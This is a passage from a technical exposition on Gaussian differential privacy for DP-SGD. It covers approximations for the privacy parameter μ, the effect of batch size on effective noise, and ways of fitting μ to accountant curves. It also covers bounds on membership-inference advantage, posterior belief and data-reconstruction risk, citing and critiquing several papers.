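Halving σ from 4 to 2 roughly doubles μ, while halving it from 1 to 0.5 multiplies μ by 5.6. The steep rise comes from rare outputs. The outputs that contribute most to χ² lie near y = 2. At σ = 0.5 that is four standard deviations from zero, and an output there is about 400 times as likely with the record in the batch as without it. (The entry for σ = 0.5 is also the least reliable in the table, for reasons given below.)

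Developers often fix the number of epochs, E = qT, the average number of times training uses each record. Substituting T = E/q gives μ ≈ √(qE(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), so at fixed σ and E, μ grows with the square root of q. Bu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the 60,000 MNIST images with an expected batch of 256, σ = 1.1 and 60 epochs, or about 14,000 steps, for which the formula gives μ = 0.57. Increasing the expected batch to 1,024 at the same σ and E would double μ to 1.15, but it would also quarter the noise in the average gradient, so a fair comparison of batch sizes has to hold μ fixed and let σ change.

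### A larger constant from an earlier theorem

The original paper on Gaussian differential privacy by Dong and colleagues contains a similar limit with a larger constant:

μ ≈ q · √(2T) · √(e^(1/σ²) Φ(1.5/σ) + 3Φ(−0.5/σ) − 2).

With q = 0.01, T = 1,000 and σ = 1, this gives μ = 0.54 instead of 0.41. The larger value is looser because Dong and colleagues, unlike Bu and colleagues, symmetrise the trade-off function at every step.

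The symbol σ also means something different in the two formulas. Dong and colleagues use replace-one neighbours and fixed-size batches, so changing a record can move the sum of clipped gradients by 2C. Their algorithm adds noise with standard deviation 2σC to that sum, so their σ = 1 corresponds to a noise multiplier of 2 in the notation used here. A developer whose code adds noise with standard deviation C would have to enter σ = 0.5, and the older formula would return about 3.3. Most of the gap between 0.41 and 3.3 comes from the neighbouring relation.

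### Effective noise and large batches

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by qN, so the noise in the average gradient is proportional to σ/q, called the effective noise. Increasing q with σ fixed lowers this ratio, but a larger q also requires a larger σ for the same privacy guarantee.

In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) work out which effect wins. They scale the noisy sum by 1/q, so that it estimates the sum of clipped gradients over the whole dataset, and split the variance of each entry into two parts:

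variance = ((1 − q)/q) · (sum of squared clipped gradient entries) + (σ/q)²,

in units where C = 1. The first part comes from the random choice of batch. It always falls as q grows and vanishes when every record enters every batch. The second is the effective noise.

The limit formula shows roughly how the second part behaves. Solving for σ at a target μ gives σ = 1/√(log(1 + μ²/(q²T))). For μ = 1 and T = 10,000:

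| q | σ needed | σ/q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.79 | 158 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 100.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Below a sampling rate q of about 1%, σ falls into the range where privacy loss grows exponentially as σ shrinks, so small batches have much higher effective noise, σ/q. Above 1%, the required σ grows almost in proportion to q, so the effective noise hardly changes. Raising q from 1% to 10% takes ten times as much computation and lowers the effective noise by about a sixth.

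Räisä and colleagues prove that the ratio σ/q needed for a fixed (ε, δ) guarantee stops depending on q as T grows. Unlike Bu and colleagues, they keep q fixed and let σ grow, because a fixed guarantee requires σ² to grow at least in proportion to T. Each step then releases 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, plus very large noise, which is hard to distinguish from releasing q plus the same noise. The total variation distance between the two versions of the entire run, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event, goes to zero. Dividing the second version by q gives a plain Gaussian mechanism with noise σ/q, so in the limit q and σ affect privacy only through that ratio.

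For finite T, they used Google's accountant to compute the smallest σ that satisfied (ε, δ)-DP at δ = 10⁻⁵. At every ε and T they tried, the effective noise fell as q grew, and it approached its limit faster at small ε.

For a single step, they proved that σ/q falls with q whenever a certain inequality holds. They conjectured that this inequality holds if ε and q are both at least 4δ, and checked this on a grid of values. Kalinin (2024), in *Notes on Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, proved the conjecture a few months later. He showed that δ strictly decreases as σ grows, which turns the conjecture into an inequality about the tail of the normal distribution. The proof still works with about 3.83 in place of 4, but not with anything smaller. For example, the inequality fails at δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = q = 3.82 × 10⁻⁶.

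Some condition of this kind is necessary, because if q is at most δ, a mechanism that publishes its batch without noise is (0, δ)-private. The effective noise is then zero, and a larger batch can only raise it. Real training runs don't use such a small q relative to δ. The cases between one step and the limit have numerical support but no proof.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that subsampling saves computation but does not improve accuracy. They compare runs with the same number of steps, so the run with larger batches also processes more data. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to fix the number of epochs instead, which makes the effect of batch size on accuracy less clear. For large σ the formula gives σ/(q√T) = 1/μ. The left side measures the noise left after averaging the gradients over the whole run, so batch size does not change this noise at a given μ. The choice between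 a few precise updates and many noisy ones is then a question of optimisation, not privacy. The privacy analysis favours larger batches only when small ones push σ towards 1 or below.

### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumed that qg is small at the outputs that matter. Those outputs lie near y = 2, where the likelihood ratio is exp(1.5/σ²), so the formula requires q · exp(1.5/σ²) to be well below 1. When q√T is around 1, this means T must be much larger than e^(3/σ²), which is about 2 at σ = 2, 20 at σ = 1, 460 at σ = 0.7 and 163,000 at σ = 0.5. A run can therefore violate this condition by having too few steps or too little noise, and noise matters far more.

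The last row of the first table is far from meeting this condition, since q · exp(1.5/σ²) is 4 at σ = 0.5. The formula gives a loss of about 4 at y = 2, but the actual loss is log 5, or 1.6. A numerical calculation of the one-step losses shows that the middle of the run's true curve is close to the curve for μ = 1.5, not the formula's 2.3.

Here the error makes the run look less private than it is in the middle of the curve. At more usual settings, the error that matters makes the run look more private than it is. In the row with σ = 1, numerical integration gives a total loss with standard deviation 0.40 under H0 and 0.41 under H1, skewed towards evidence of presence. In the middle, the true curve matches μ = 0.41, as the formula predicts. At a false positive rate of 1% it matches μ = 0.43, and the gap grows further into the tail. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives ε ≈ 1.6, while the exact value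 is about 1.8. The smaller δ is, the more ε depends on the tail, where the formula is wrong.

Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, whose accountant computes the curve numerically, found that the formula's privacy profile lies below the true one, so the formula overstates privacy. Bu and colleagues had checked their limit on a case in which it works well. They cut the σ = 1.1 run to 234 steps, raised q to keep q√T the same, and found that the exact and Gaussian curves were almost identical. They reported numerical trouble at small σ and left it to future work. Their experiments include a model trained with σ = 0.5 for 23,000 steps, for which they report μ = 4.78, well outside the safe range.

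Whether the formula overstates or understates the privacy loss matters most when a developer uses it to justify adding less noise. For 20 epochs on MNIST, the moments accountant requires σ = 1.3 to reach ε = 1.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while Bu and colleagues used the formula to report the same ε with σ = 1.06. Part of this reduction is justified, because the moments accountant overestimates ε. But the formula is a limit and not an upper bound on the privacy loss, so it does not prove that the run with σ = 1.06 is (1.34, 10⁻⁵)-private.

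Their broader point about single (ε, δ) pairs still holds despite this objection. For the model with σ = 1.1 and μ = 0.57, the Gaussian curve gives a lower bound of about 78% on the sum of any test's false positive and false negative rates. The moments accountant's ε of 3.01 alone gives a lower bound of only 9.4%. The approximation error is tiny compared with the gap between these bounds.

#### Corrections to the limit

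The Berry–Esseen theorem puts a hard limit on how far a sum of independent variables can be from normal. Dong and colleagues use it to turn their version of the limit into a true guarantee. DP-SGD is f-DP with

f(α) = max{G_μ(α + γ) − γ, 0},

where γ is 0.56/√T times the ratio of the loss's third absolute moment to the cube of its standard deviation. The guarantee moves the Gaussian curve down and to the left by γ. At q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 1,000, γ is roughly 0.09. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guarantee allows a true positive rate of about 30%, when the real figure is about 3%. Because γ shrinks only with 1/√T, the bound says little about attacks with few false positives unless the run is extremely long.

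Zheng and colleagues use an Edgeworth expansion, which adds terms for skewness and higher moments to the normal approximation. They also drop an assumption that the loss has the same variance under both hypotheses. If F₀ and F₁ are the distributions of the standardised total loss under H0 and H1, the exact trade-off function is

f(α) = F₁((F₀⁻¹(1 − α) − m) · s₀/s₁),

where s₀ and s₁ are the two standard deviations and m is the gap between the two means divided by s₀. The Gaussian limit replaces both distributions with the normal one and sets s₀/s₁ to 1. Zheng and colleagues observed that this handles asymmetric curves poorly, and the subsampled Gaussian is asymmetric. Their method keeps the ratio and expands both distributions. When every step is identical, its cost does not depend on T.

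The expansion is more accurate than the plain limit, but it can still overestimate or underestimate the privacy loss, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to bound the error or use a numerical accountant. Since accountants now take seconds or less, the formula is most useful for planning a run and understanding how the parameters interact.

### Fitting μ to the accountant's curve

The Gaussian shape is still useful, even if the formula for μ is not a guarantee. Gomez and colleagues compute the exact curve with an accountant and then find the smallest μ for which G_μ lies on or below it. The accountant's curve consists of straight segments, so it is enough to check the points (αᵢ, βᵢ) where they meet:

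μ = the largest value of Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ).

This takes microseconds. The fitted μ is conservative, because the Gaussian curve never guarantees more privacy than the accountant's curve does.

They call the misfit "regret" and measure it with the same shift, down and to the left, that they used to score single (ε, δ) pairs. Suppose an adversary starts with some prior probability that the record is present and makes as few errors as possible. Regret is also the most by which the summary can understate that adversary's error rate, over all priors. The summary can overstate the adversarial advantage by at most twice the regret. Gomez and colleagues treat a regret below 0.01 as negligible, which limits this overstatement to two percentage points.

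For the image-classification run with σ = 9.4 and 2,000 steps, the fit gives μ = 1.57, and the limit formula gives 1.56. The fitted Gaussian curve has a regret of about 0.001, while the single (ε, δ) pair and the full Rényi curve both have regrets above 0.2. By comparison, summarising the Laplace mechanism with noise scale 1 by ε = 1 gives a regret of 0.034, even though ε was designed for that mechanism.

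The value μ = 1.57 does not hold at every false positive rate α. With probability q^T, the target record enters every batch, and the output then has the same distribution as without sampling. This case dominates when α is low enough, so the smallest μ that holds at every α is √T/σ, or 4.76 for this run. However, a calculation using the skewness of the loss suggests that μ = 1.6 is enough until α falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, where an accountant using ordinary computer arithmetic cannot follow the curve. The value 1.57 is therefore a guarantee down to the accountant's numerical floor, which is far below any error rate that an attack could reach or a test could measure.

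Gomez and colleagues varied σ, q and T to see when the fit is good. More steps and more noise always improved it. For a fixed σ and T, the regret rose and fell irregularly as q changed. Their rule of thumb is that any run with σ ≥ 2 and T ≥ 400 has a regret below 0.01. Many runs on large datasets use less noise than that, including VaultGemma, with σ = 0.614. A developer in that range should compute the regret instead of assuming that it is small.

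### Reporting μ instead of ε

Gomez and colleagues argue that papers should report the fitted μ in place of ε at a chosen δ. They set three requirements for a reported guarantee:

- it should consist of one or two numbers, one of which acts as a privacy budget;
- a smaller budget should always mean a more private mechanism;
- the numbers should describe the mechanisms that people actually use with little loss.

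The full privacy profile fails the first requirement, an (ε, δ) pair fails the second and third, and a bound on Rényi divergences fails the third. A Gaussian μ meets all three for DP-SGD, and a reader can compute the whole curve from it, including ε at any δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 0.5 corresponds to ε ≈ 2, μ = 1 to a little over 4, and μ = 2 to about 10.

The proposal also covers some releases outside machine learning, such as the 2020 census, which the United States Census Bureau protected with an algorithm called TopDown. An earlier team needed more than nine hours on 96 processors to compute TopDown's trade-off curve. Gomez and colleagues computed it in a few seconds on a laptop and found that μ = 2.702 describes the curve closely.

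To show the benefit, the paper restates a published table of image-classification results, replacing the columns for ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 with μ = 0.21, 0.39, 0.72 and 1.3. These four values need correcting. The last column includes the run with σ = 9.4, for which the paper reports μ = 1.57 elsewhere. The listed values match the limit formula for 60,000 images, but the run used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With 50,000, the formula gives 0.25, 0.46, 0.86 and 1.56. The restated table also puts ImageNet results in the same columns, although the original paper computed their ε at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵, and the same ε at a smaller δ means a smaller μ. These errors do not affect the method, but μ has to be computed from each run's own parameters, not converted from column headings.

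Gomez and colleagues point out that the definition of Gaussian differential privacy does not involve a limit. Some researchers regard it as an asymptotic notion, good only in the limit of many steps, but this confuses the definition with one way of estimating μ, which uses the central limit theorem. Fitting μ to an accountant's curve does not use that theorem.

Others say that μ together with its regret is just another pair of parameters, no better than ε and δ. Gomez and colleagues reply that the regret does not change what μ means. Two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ, whereas μ is a valid bound whatever the regret is, and a large regret means only that the bound is loose. This reply is persuasive for guarantees but less so for ranking mechanisms, because a mechanism with a loose μ may have a larger μ than one with a tight μ and still be more private.

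Gomez and colleagues list mechanisms that suit the proposal badly. If an analyst knows only that a mechanism satisfies some ε with δ = 0, the best available μ is −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)). For randomised response, the mechanism with the least privacy at a given ε, this curve is far too pessimistic at low false positive rates, and the regret in their example is 0.058. If the analyst knows only a single pair with δ > 0, no finite μ is valid, because the mechanism might reveal the record outright with probability δ, which a Gaussian curve rules out. In these cases they recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy profile, alongside the usual ε.

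## From the curve to bounds on adversarial advantage

A trade-off function covers every test that an adversary could run. A hospital deciding whether to release a model may want something plainer, such as how often an attacker could guess correctly that a patient was in the data. The adversarial advantage η, the largest gap between true and false positive rates that any test can reach, provides such a figure:

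η = max over α of 1 − α − f(α).

Here 1 − f(α) is the highest possible true positive rate at false positive rate α. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) describes f-DP as a bound on the ROC curve of the worst-case attack, and η is the greatest height of that curve above the diagonal.

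If the record is equally likely to be present or absent, a test is right with probability ½(1 − α) + ½(1 − β). The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + η)/2. If η = 0.16, no attacker can be right more than 58% of the time.

### Equivalent forms of η

Setting ε = 0 in the conversion formula δ(ε) = sup over α of 1 − f(α) − e^ε α gives the definition of η, so η = δ(0). Any accountant that computes δ at a chosen ε can therefore compute η.

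At ε = 0 the hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of A₁(S) − A₀(S) over all sets S of outputs, which is the total variation distance η between the two distributions. Swapping A₀ and A₁ doesn't change η, because the complement of S gives the same difference with the two swapped. An analyst who needs only η can therefore compute it for either the add or the remove direction.

For a symmetric trade-off function, η can be read off at the point α\* where f(α\*) = α\*:

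η = 1 − 2α\*.

To prove this, take any point (α, f(α)) on the curve. By symmetry, its mirror image (f(α), α) is also on the curve. Their midpoint has both coordinates equal to (α + f(α))/2, and by convexity it lies on or above the curve. A point on the diagonal lies on or above the curve only if its coordinates are at least α\*, so α + f(α) ≥ 2α\*. Hence 1 − α − f(α) is at most 1 − 2α\*, and it equals that value at α\*.

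The shortcut fails for asymmetric curves. For the clinic that publishes a patient's record with probability 10%, f(α) = 0.9(1 − α), which meets the diagonal at α = 0.474. The shortcut gives η = 0.053, but the true value is 0.1, attained at α = 0. For one sampled step at q = 0.01 and σ = 1, the shortcut gives 0.0034 instead of 0.0038.

For the Gaussian curve G_μ, the two error rates are equal at the threshold μ/2, where both are Φ(−μ/2). Therefore

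η = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1,

which is close to 0.4μ when μ is small.

With privacy losses, the best test for η answers "present" when the total loss is above zero, meaning that the output is more likely with the record than without it. If Y is the total loss with the record present and X the total loss with it absent, then

η = Pr[Y > 0] − Pr[X > 0].

Outputs with a loss of exactly zero are equally likely under both hypotheses, so how the test treats them doesn't affect the advantage. Kulynych and colleagues prove that this difference, calculated for a discrete dominating pair, is an upper bound on the advantage against the mechanism itself. The coarse grid used earlier for the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 shows how tight the bound is. For one step, the probabilities of a positive loss under the two hypotheses are 0.532 and 0.149, so η = 0.383, which is exact because ε = 0 is a grid point. For two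 steps they are 0.672 and 0.134, so the bound is 0.538, against an exact value of 0.520.

### Several routes for the same run

Consider a run with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 1,000. One step has

η = q(2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1) = 0.01 × 0.383 ≈ 0.0038.

| Route to η for the whole run | Result |
|---|---|
| Add up the advantages of the 1,000 steps | 3.8 |
| Convert the single pair ε = 1.8, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 |
| Apply Pinsker's inequality | 0.20 |
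| Use the Gaussian limit, μ = 0.41 | 0.16 |

Adding the δ values of successive mechanisms gives a valid bound at ε = 0, but the bound exceeds 1 after 261 steps and then gives no information. It is loose because evidence from different steps partly cancels, so the total evidence grows with the square root of T rather than in proportion to T.

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(K/2), where K is the mean privacy loss when the record is present. K is easy to compute because mean losses add across steps. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues obtained this bound from a Rényi accountant in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022). This works because K is the limit of the Rényi divergence as its order falls to 1. For a Gaussian curve the bound equals μ/2, which is about 25% too high for small μ.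 Once μ reaches 2, the bound is at least 1 and therefore trivial, although the true η at μ = 2 is 0.68.

The last row is a good approximation here because the limit is accurate in the middle of this run's curve, but it is not a guarantee. A numerical accountant gives a guaranteed figure through the formula with X and Y.

The advantage of one step does not determine the advantage of a run, so the full curve is needed. The clinic's mechanism and randomised response with p = 0.55 both have η = 0.1. After ten repetitions on the same record with fresh randomness, η is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 for the clinic's mechanism but only 0.24 for randomised response. DP-SGD shows the same effect in a milder form. If we match one sampled step to a Gaussian curve by its advantage, we get μ ≈ 0.0096, and 1,000 steps with that curve would have η = 0.12. The true η is higher because rare outputs that give strong evidence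 add little to the advantage of one step but much more to that of a long run.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also give an exact bound for the whole run. It is the total variation distance between T draws from N(0, σ²) and T draws from the mixture (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²). Their proof must handle an adaptive adversary, whose last step may depend on everything before it. With the earlier outputs fixed, the earlier steps affect the last one only through a weight a, the ratio of those outputs' probabilities under the two hypotheses. They show that for any a the last step is most revealing when the gradient has full length, so they replace that step with this worst case. It then no longer depends on the other steps, so they can move it to the front and repeat the argument for the next one.

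To compute the distance, they simulate runs with the record present and average 1 − e^(−Y), counting it as zero when Y is negative. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so a million simulated runs give a standard error of at most 0.0005.

### What a single pair implies

An (ε, δ) guarantee on its own has a trade-off function made of straight segments, whose corner lies on the diagonal at (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The identity η = 1 − 2α\* then gives

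η ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

No better bound can be derived from the pair (ε, δ) alone, because some mechanisms attain this one. DP-SGD is not close to attaining it. In a setting with ε = 4, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that this conversion bounds the advantage at about 0.97, while their direct analysis gives about 0.36. The lower figure is what one would expect from a Gaussian curve, since ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.92, for which η = 0.35.

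The gap is wider for the image-classification run with fitted μ = 1.57, where the single pair gives η ≤ 0.999 and the curve gives η ≤ 0.57.

The bound depends heavily on which (ε, δ) pair is taken from the profile. For the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, the upper bound on η is 0.975 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 0.77 at ε = 2 and 0.53 at ε = 1. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to η ≤ δ, which gives the exact advantage, 0.383. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern for one step of DP-SGD. The conventional choice, ε at a tiny δ, is therefore one of the least informative points on the profile for bounding the advantage.

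### Confident attacks on a few people

Advantage is an average over all of a mechanism's possible outputs, so it can be small even if a few outputs reveal a great deal. The clinic's mechanism and randomised response with p = 0.55 both limit an attacker to 55% accuracy at even prior odds. With randomised response, no answer is more than 1.22 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so nobody's membership is ever close to certain. The clinic's mechanism, however, completely exposes one patient in ten, and an attacker who accuses someone only when their record appears makes no false accusations.

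For this reason, Carlini and co-workers argued in 2022 that researchers should report an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate. An attacker who plans to blackmail people, or an insurer that wants to refuse them, may not care about being right on average, only about the cases where the evidence is strong. For a Gaussian curve the highest true positive rate is

1 − G_μ(α) = Φ(μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

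The next table gives it for several μ, using values that Gomez and colleagues tabulate.

| μ | η | at α = 0.01% | at α = 0.1% | at α = 1% | at α = 10% | at α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03% | 0.23% | 1.9% | 15.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06% | 0.48% | 3.4% | 21.7% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.33% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.3% | 5.6% | 20.4% | 58.6% | 93.3% |
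| 2 | 0.68 | 4.3% | 13.8% | 37.2% | 76.4% | 97.7% |

In every row, the true positive rate falls more slowly than the false positive rate, so the ratio of true to false positive rate rises. As the false positive rate falls from 10% to 0.01%, this ratio rises from about 8 to more than 400 at μ = 2, but only from 2 to 6 at μ = 0.5. Reducing μ therefore weakens confident attacks much more than the change in η would suggest.

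For the run with μ = 1.57, the upper bound on the true positive rate is 61% at a false positive rate of 10%, 22% at 1%, and 6% at 0.1%. The bound from that run's single (ε, δ) pair is above 99.9% at all three false positive rates.

A bound on η alone also limits these rates, because the true positive rate can't exceed α + η, but the limit is weak when α is small. Cherubin and colleagues compared it with the trade-off function for a run with q = 0.0001, σ = 2 and 50 epochs. At a false positive rate of 10%, the true positive rate is at most 12.8% using η and 11.3% using the curve. At 1%, the bounds are 3.8% and 1.2%, so nearly all of the apparent gain over guessing comes from using η instead of the full curve.

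When σ is around 1 or below, a run's curve departs from the Gaussian shape at low false positive rates. An analyst who computes μ from η and then looks up the true positive rate in the table will therefore get a slightly low value.

### From error rates to belief

Error rates describe a test before anyone runs it. A patient may care more about what an attacker will believe afterwards, and that depends on what the attacker believed before. Let π be the attacker's prior probability that the record is present. After an output with privacy loss L, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by e^L, so the posterior probability is

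πe^L / (πe^L + 1 − π).

If a mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, L never exceeds ε, so replacing L with ε gives an upper bound on the attacker's posterior. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives a bound of this kind and notes that a stronger guarantee keeps the attacker closer to guessing from the prior alone. With a prior of 50%, the bound is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. With a prior of 1%, ε = 8 still allows a posterior of 97%.

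DP-SGD has no such ceiling, because Gaussian noise can produce outputs with arbitrarily large loss. The posterior is then a random variable, and *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) treats it as one. Its distribution is easy to work out for a Gaussian mechanism because the loss L is normal, with variance μ² and mean μ²/2 if the record is present or −μ²/2 if it is absent. With μ = 1 and even prior odds, the attacker's median posterior is 62% if the record is present, and it exceeds 90% in 4.5% of cases. If the record is absent, the attacker still becomes more than 90% sure of its presence in 0.35% of cases.

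With a prior of 10%, the attacker needs the same likelihood ratio of 9 to reach a posterior of 50%, which again happens for 4.5% of present records. Always answering "absent" would be right 90% of the time, and the best use of the output raises this only to 90.1%. With a prior of 1%, the posterior passes 50% for about two present records in 100,000.

The formula also turns a point on the trade-off curve into the probability that a positive answer is correct, which is

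π(1 − f(α)) / (π(1 − f(α)) + (1 − π)α)

for the best test at false positive rate α. At μ = 1 and α = 1%, this is 90% for a prior of 50%, 51% for a prior of 10% and 9% for a prior of 1%.

The choice of prior is partly a policy decision. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) recommends considering every prior between 0 and 1, because a narrower range builds in assumptions about outside information that may stop being true. This makes sense for a model whose weights are public, since nobody can recall them if better outside information appears later. An analysis for one fixed prior is still useful for explaining the risk to the people in the data.

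Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the bound to (ε, δ) guarantees, claiming that at even prior odds the posterior stays below 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) with probability 1 − δ. This doesn't follow from (ε, δ)-differential privacy, because the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε can be larger than δ, as it is for the Gaussian mechanism. The claim does hold under probabilistic differential privacy, a stricter condition that limits this probability to δ.

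The question is harder to pose for replace-one neighbours, because the absence of one record implies the presence of another. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that many deployments use this relation, but that earlier work had no bounds on the posterior-to-prior ratio for it when δ is above zero. The paper gives such bounds for beliefs about inclusion, and a formula for the Gaussian mechanism that limits how often the bounds can fail.

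### Guessing attributes and reconstructing records

In many settings, membership isn't secret. A census, for example, is known to include nearly the whole population, and the sensitive part is people's answers. An attacker may then try to work out an unknown field of a record (attribute inference), recover the record exactly or approximately (reconstruction), or find a description that fits exactly one person in the data (singling out). Cohen and Nissim formalized singling out in 2020 to make precise a term in European data-protection law.

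One bound covers all of these attacks. Let the baseline κ be the best success rate that an attacker could reach without seeing the output, using only prior knowledge. Then

success rate ≤ 1 − f(κ).

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) and *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) each proved a version for reconstruction. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the other attacks. The attacker in these results knows every record except the target and has a probability distribution over what the target might be.

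The proof turns any such attack into a membership test.

1. Suppose the mechanism runs without the target record z. The output then contains no information about z, so the attack succeeds with some probability a(z) whose average over the possible targets is at most κ.
2. For a fixed z, consider the test that answers "present" whenever the attack's guess about z is correct. Its false positive rate is a(z), so its true positive rate, which is the attack's success rate when z is in the data, is at most 1 − f(a(z)).
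3. Average over the possible targets. Because 1 − f is concave, the average of 1 − f(a(z)) is at most 1 − f evaluated at the average of a(z). Because 1 − f never decreases, that is at most 1 − f(κ).

Under add/remove adjacency, the argument uses only the order in which H0 is "record absent", so an analyst can use the composed curve for that order directly and avoid the small loss from symmetrising it.

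The table of true positive rates can therefore also be read with its column headings as baselines. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, in which the attacker wants to recover a four-digit number plate. There are 10,000 possible numbers, so the baseline is 0.01%. The attacker's chance rises to at most 0.33% at μ = 1 and at most 4.3% at μ = 2. For a yes-or-no attribute with even odds, the success rate at μ = 1 is at most 84%.

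An attacker can reach this last figure, even though the best membership test at μ = 1 is right only 69% of the time. Suppose the two possible values of the attribute produce opposite gradients of full length, and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 without sampling. The output is centred at +1 or −1, and guessing from its sign is right with probability Φ(1) = 84%. Kulynych and colleagues conjecture that some non-trivial setting attains their bound. This example confirms it, since 1 − G_μ(½) = Φ(μ) for every μ.

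A release raises the success rate above the baseline κ by at most 1 − f(κ) − κ, and the maximum of this expression over κ is η. So η limits how many percentage points a release can add to the success rate of any of these attacks, whatever the baseline.

#### How much the curve improves on earlier bounds

Earlier work by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes had bounded reconstruction through Rényi divergences. For training without sampling, where μ = √T/σ, their bound is

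exp(−(√(log(1/κ)) − μ/√2)²)

as long as the difference inside the brackets is positive. With ten equally likely candidates and μ = 1 it gives 52%, while 1 − f(κ) gives 39%. The older bound reaches 100% at μ = 2.15, where the curve still limits the attacker to 81%.

Hayes and colleagues estimate 1 − f(κ) for DP-SGD by simulation. They draw many runs with the record absent, compute the likelihood ratio of each, keep the fraction κ with the highest ratios, sum those ratios and divide by the total number of runs. With a million runs, they show that the error in choosing the cut-off is below 0.002 with high probability. This is accurate enough for guessing among ten candidates but not for guessing a four-digit number, where the baseline is only 0.0001. A numerical accountant computes the same curve without sampling error and, as Kulynych and colleagues stress, gives a provable bound.

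Hayes and colleagues showed by simulation that ε is a poor guide to reconstruction. They fixed ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 100, and adjusted σ as they varied q. With ten candidates, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate was about 20% at q = 0.01 and about 35% at q = 0.99. At q = 0.01, the target misses all 100 batches in 37% of runs, and in those runs the output contains nothing about it. When the target does enter a batch, the output can be strong evidence because the noise is low. At a tiny δ, ε reflects the rare runs that reveal the most, whereas the success of an attacker who starts with a 10% chance depends mostly on typical runs.

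The state-level release of the 2020 United States census has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Kulynych and colleagues compare upper bounds on how much the release could raise the success rate of attribute inference. The bound is more than 99 percentage points with the standard conversion from (ε, δ), 73 with an analysis through Rényi divergences, and 52 with the trade-off function.

They also state that for a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 the limit falls below 0.001 percentage points, which can't be right. The function 1 − f(κ) − κ is concave and never negative, so if it reaches 0.52 somewhere, it must be at least 0.52/10,000, or about 0.005 percentage points, at this prevalence. A Gaussian curve with the same maximum gives about 1 percentage point, so an attacker's chance of success could rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%, though the risk would still be small in absolute terms.

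#### Choosing the baseline

A bound of this type is useful only if its baseline is realistic. Kulynych and colleagues discuss a model trained on medical records that include HIV status. An attacker who targets nobody in particular, such as a marketer, might guess from the prevalence in the general population. A journalist who has looked up one person's age, city and other details can start from a much better guess. At μ = 1, a baseline of 0.1% allows an increase of 1.7 percentage points, while a baseline of 10% allows 29. Kulynych and colleagues warn against privacy theatre, in which a company could make a release look safe by assuming an ignorant attacker. For public model releases they suggest using η, which covers every baseline.

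The bound also covers only one record at a time, like the guarantee it comes from. If each record is a web page, κ and 1 − f(κ) apply to a secret that appears on one page, but not to an address that appears on twenty.

### Closed-form bounds

Cherubin and colleagues wanted formulas that a developer could evaluate instantly. They replace each step's mixture, in which the output is centred at 1 with probability q and at 0 otherwise, with a single Gaussian centred at the average, q. Under replace-one neighbours with opposite gradients, the two hypotheses then differ by 2q at each of T steps, and the total variation distance between two Gaussians gives

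η ≈ erf(q√T/(√2 σ)) = 2Φ(q√T/σ) − 1.

The formula is much faster to compute than a numerical accountant's answer, but it is approximate. Their theorem includes an error term of order √(qT)/σ, which is about 3 for the run with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 1,000, so the theorem alone guarantees nothing for that run. Their numerical comparisons at q = 0.001 had errors of at most about 0.01 for σ ≥ 1 and up to 50 epochs, and about 0.02 at 100 epochs. They advise against using the formula when σ is below 1.

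The error tends to understate the risk, because averaging the centre throws away the rare outputs that give strong evidence. For the example run the formula gives 0.25. Repeating the derivation of the Gaussian limit for replace-one neighbours gives

μ ≈ q√(2T(e^(1/σ²) − e^(−1/σ²))),

which is 0.69 here, and η = 0.27. Under add/remove the same run has η = 0.16. Mahloujifar and colleagues convert between the relations by doubling the add/remove advantage, which would give 0.33. Doubling is always safe, but it overshoots.

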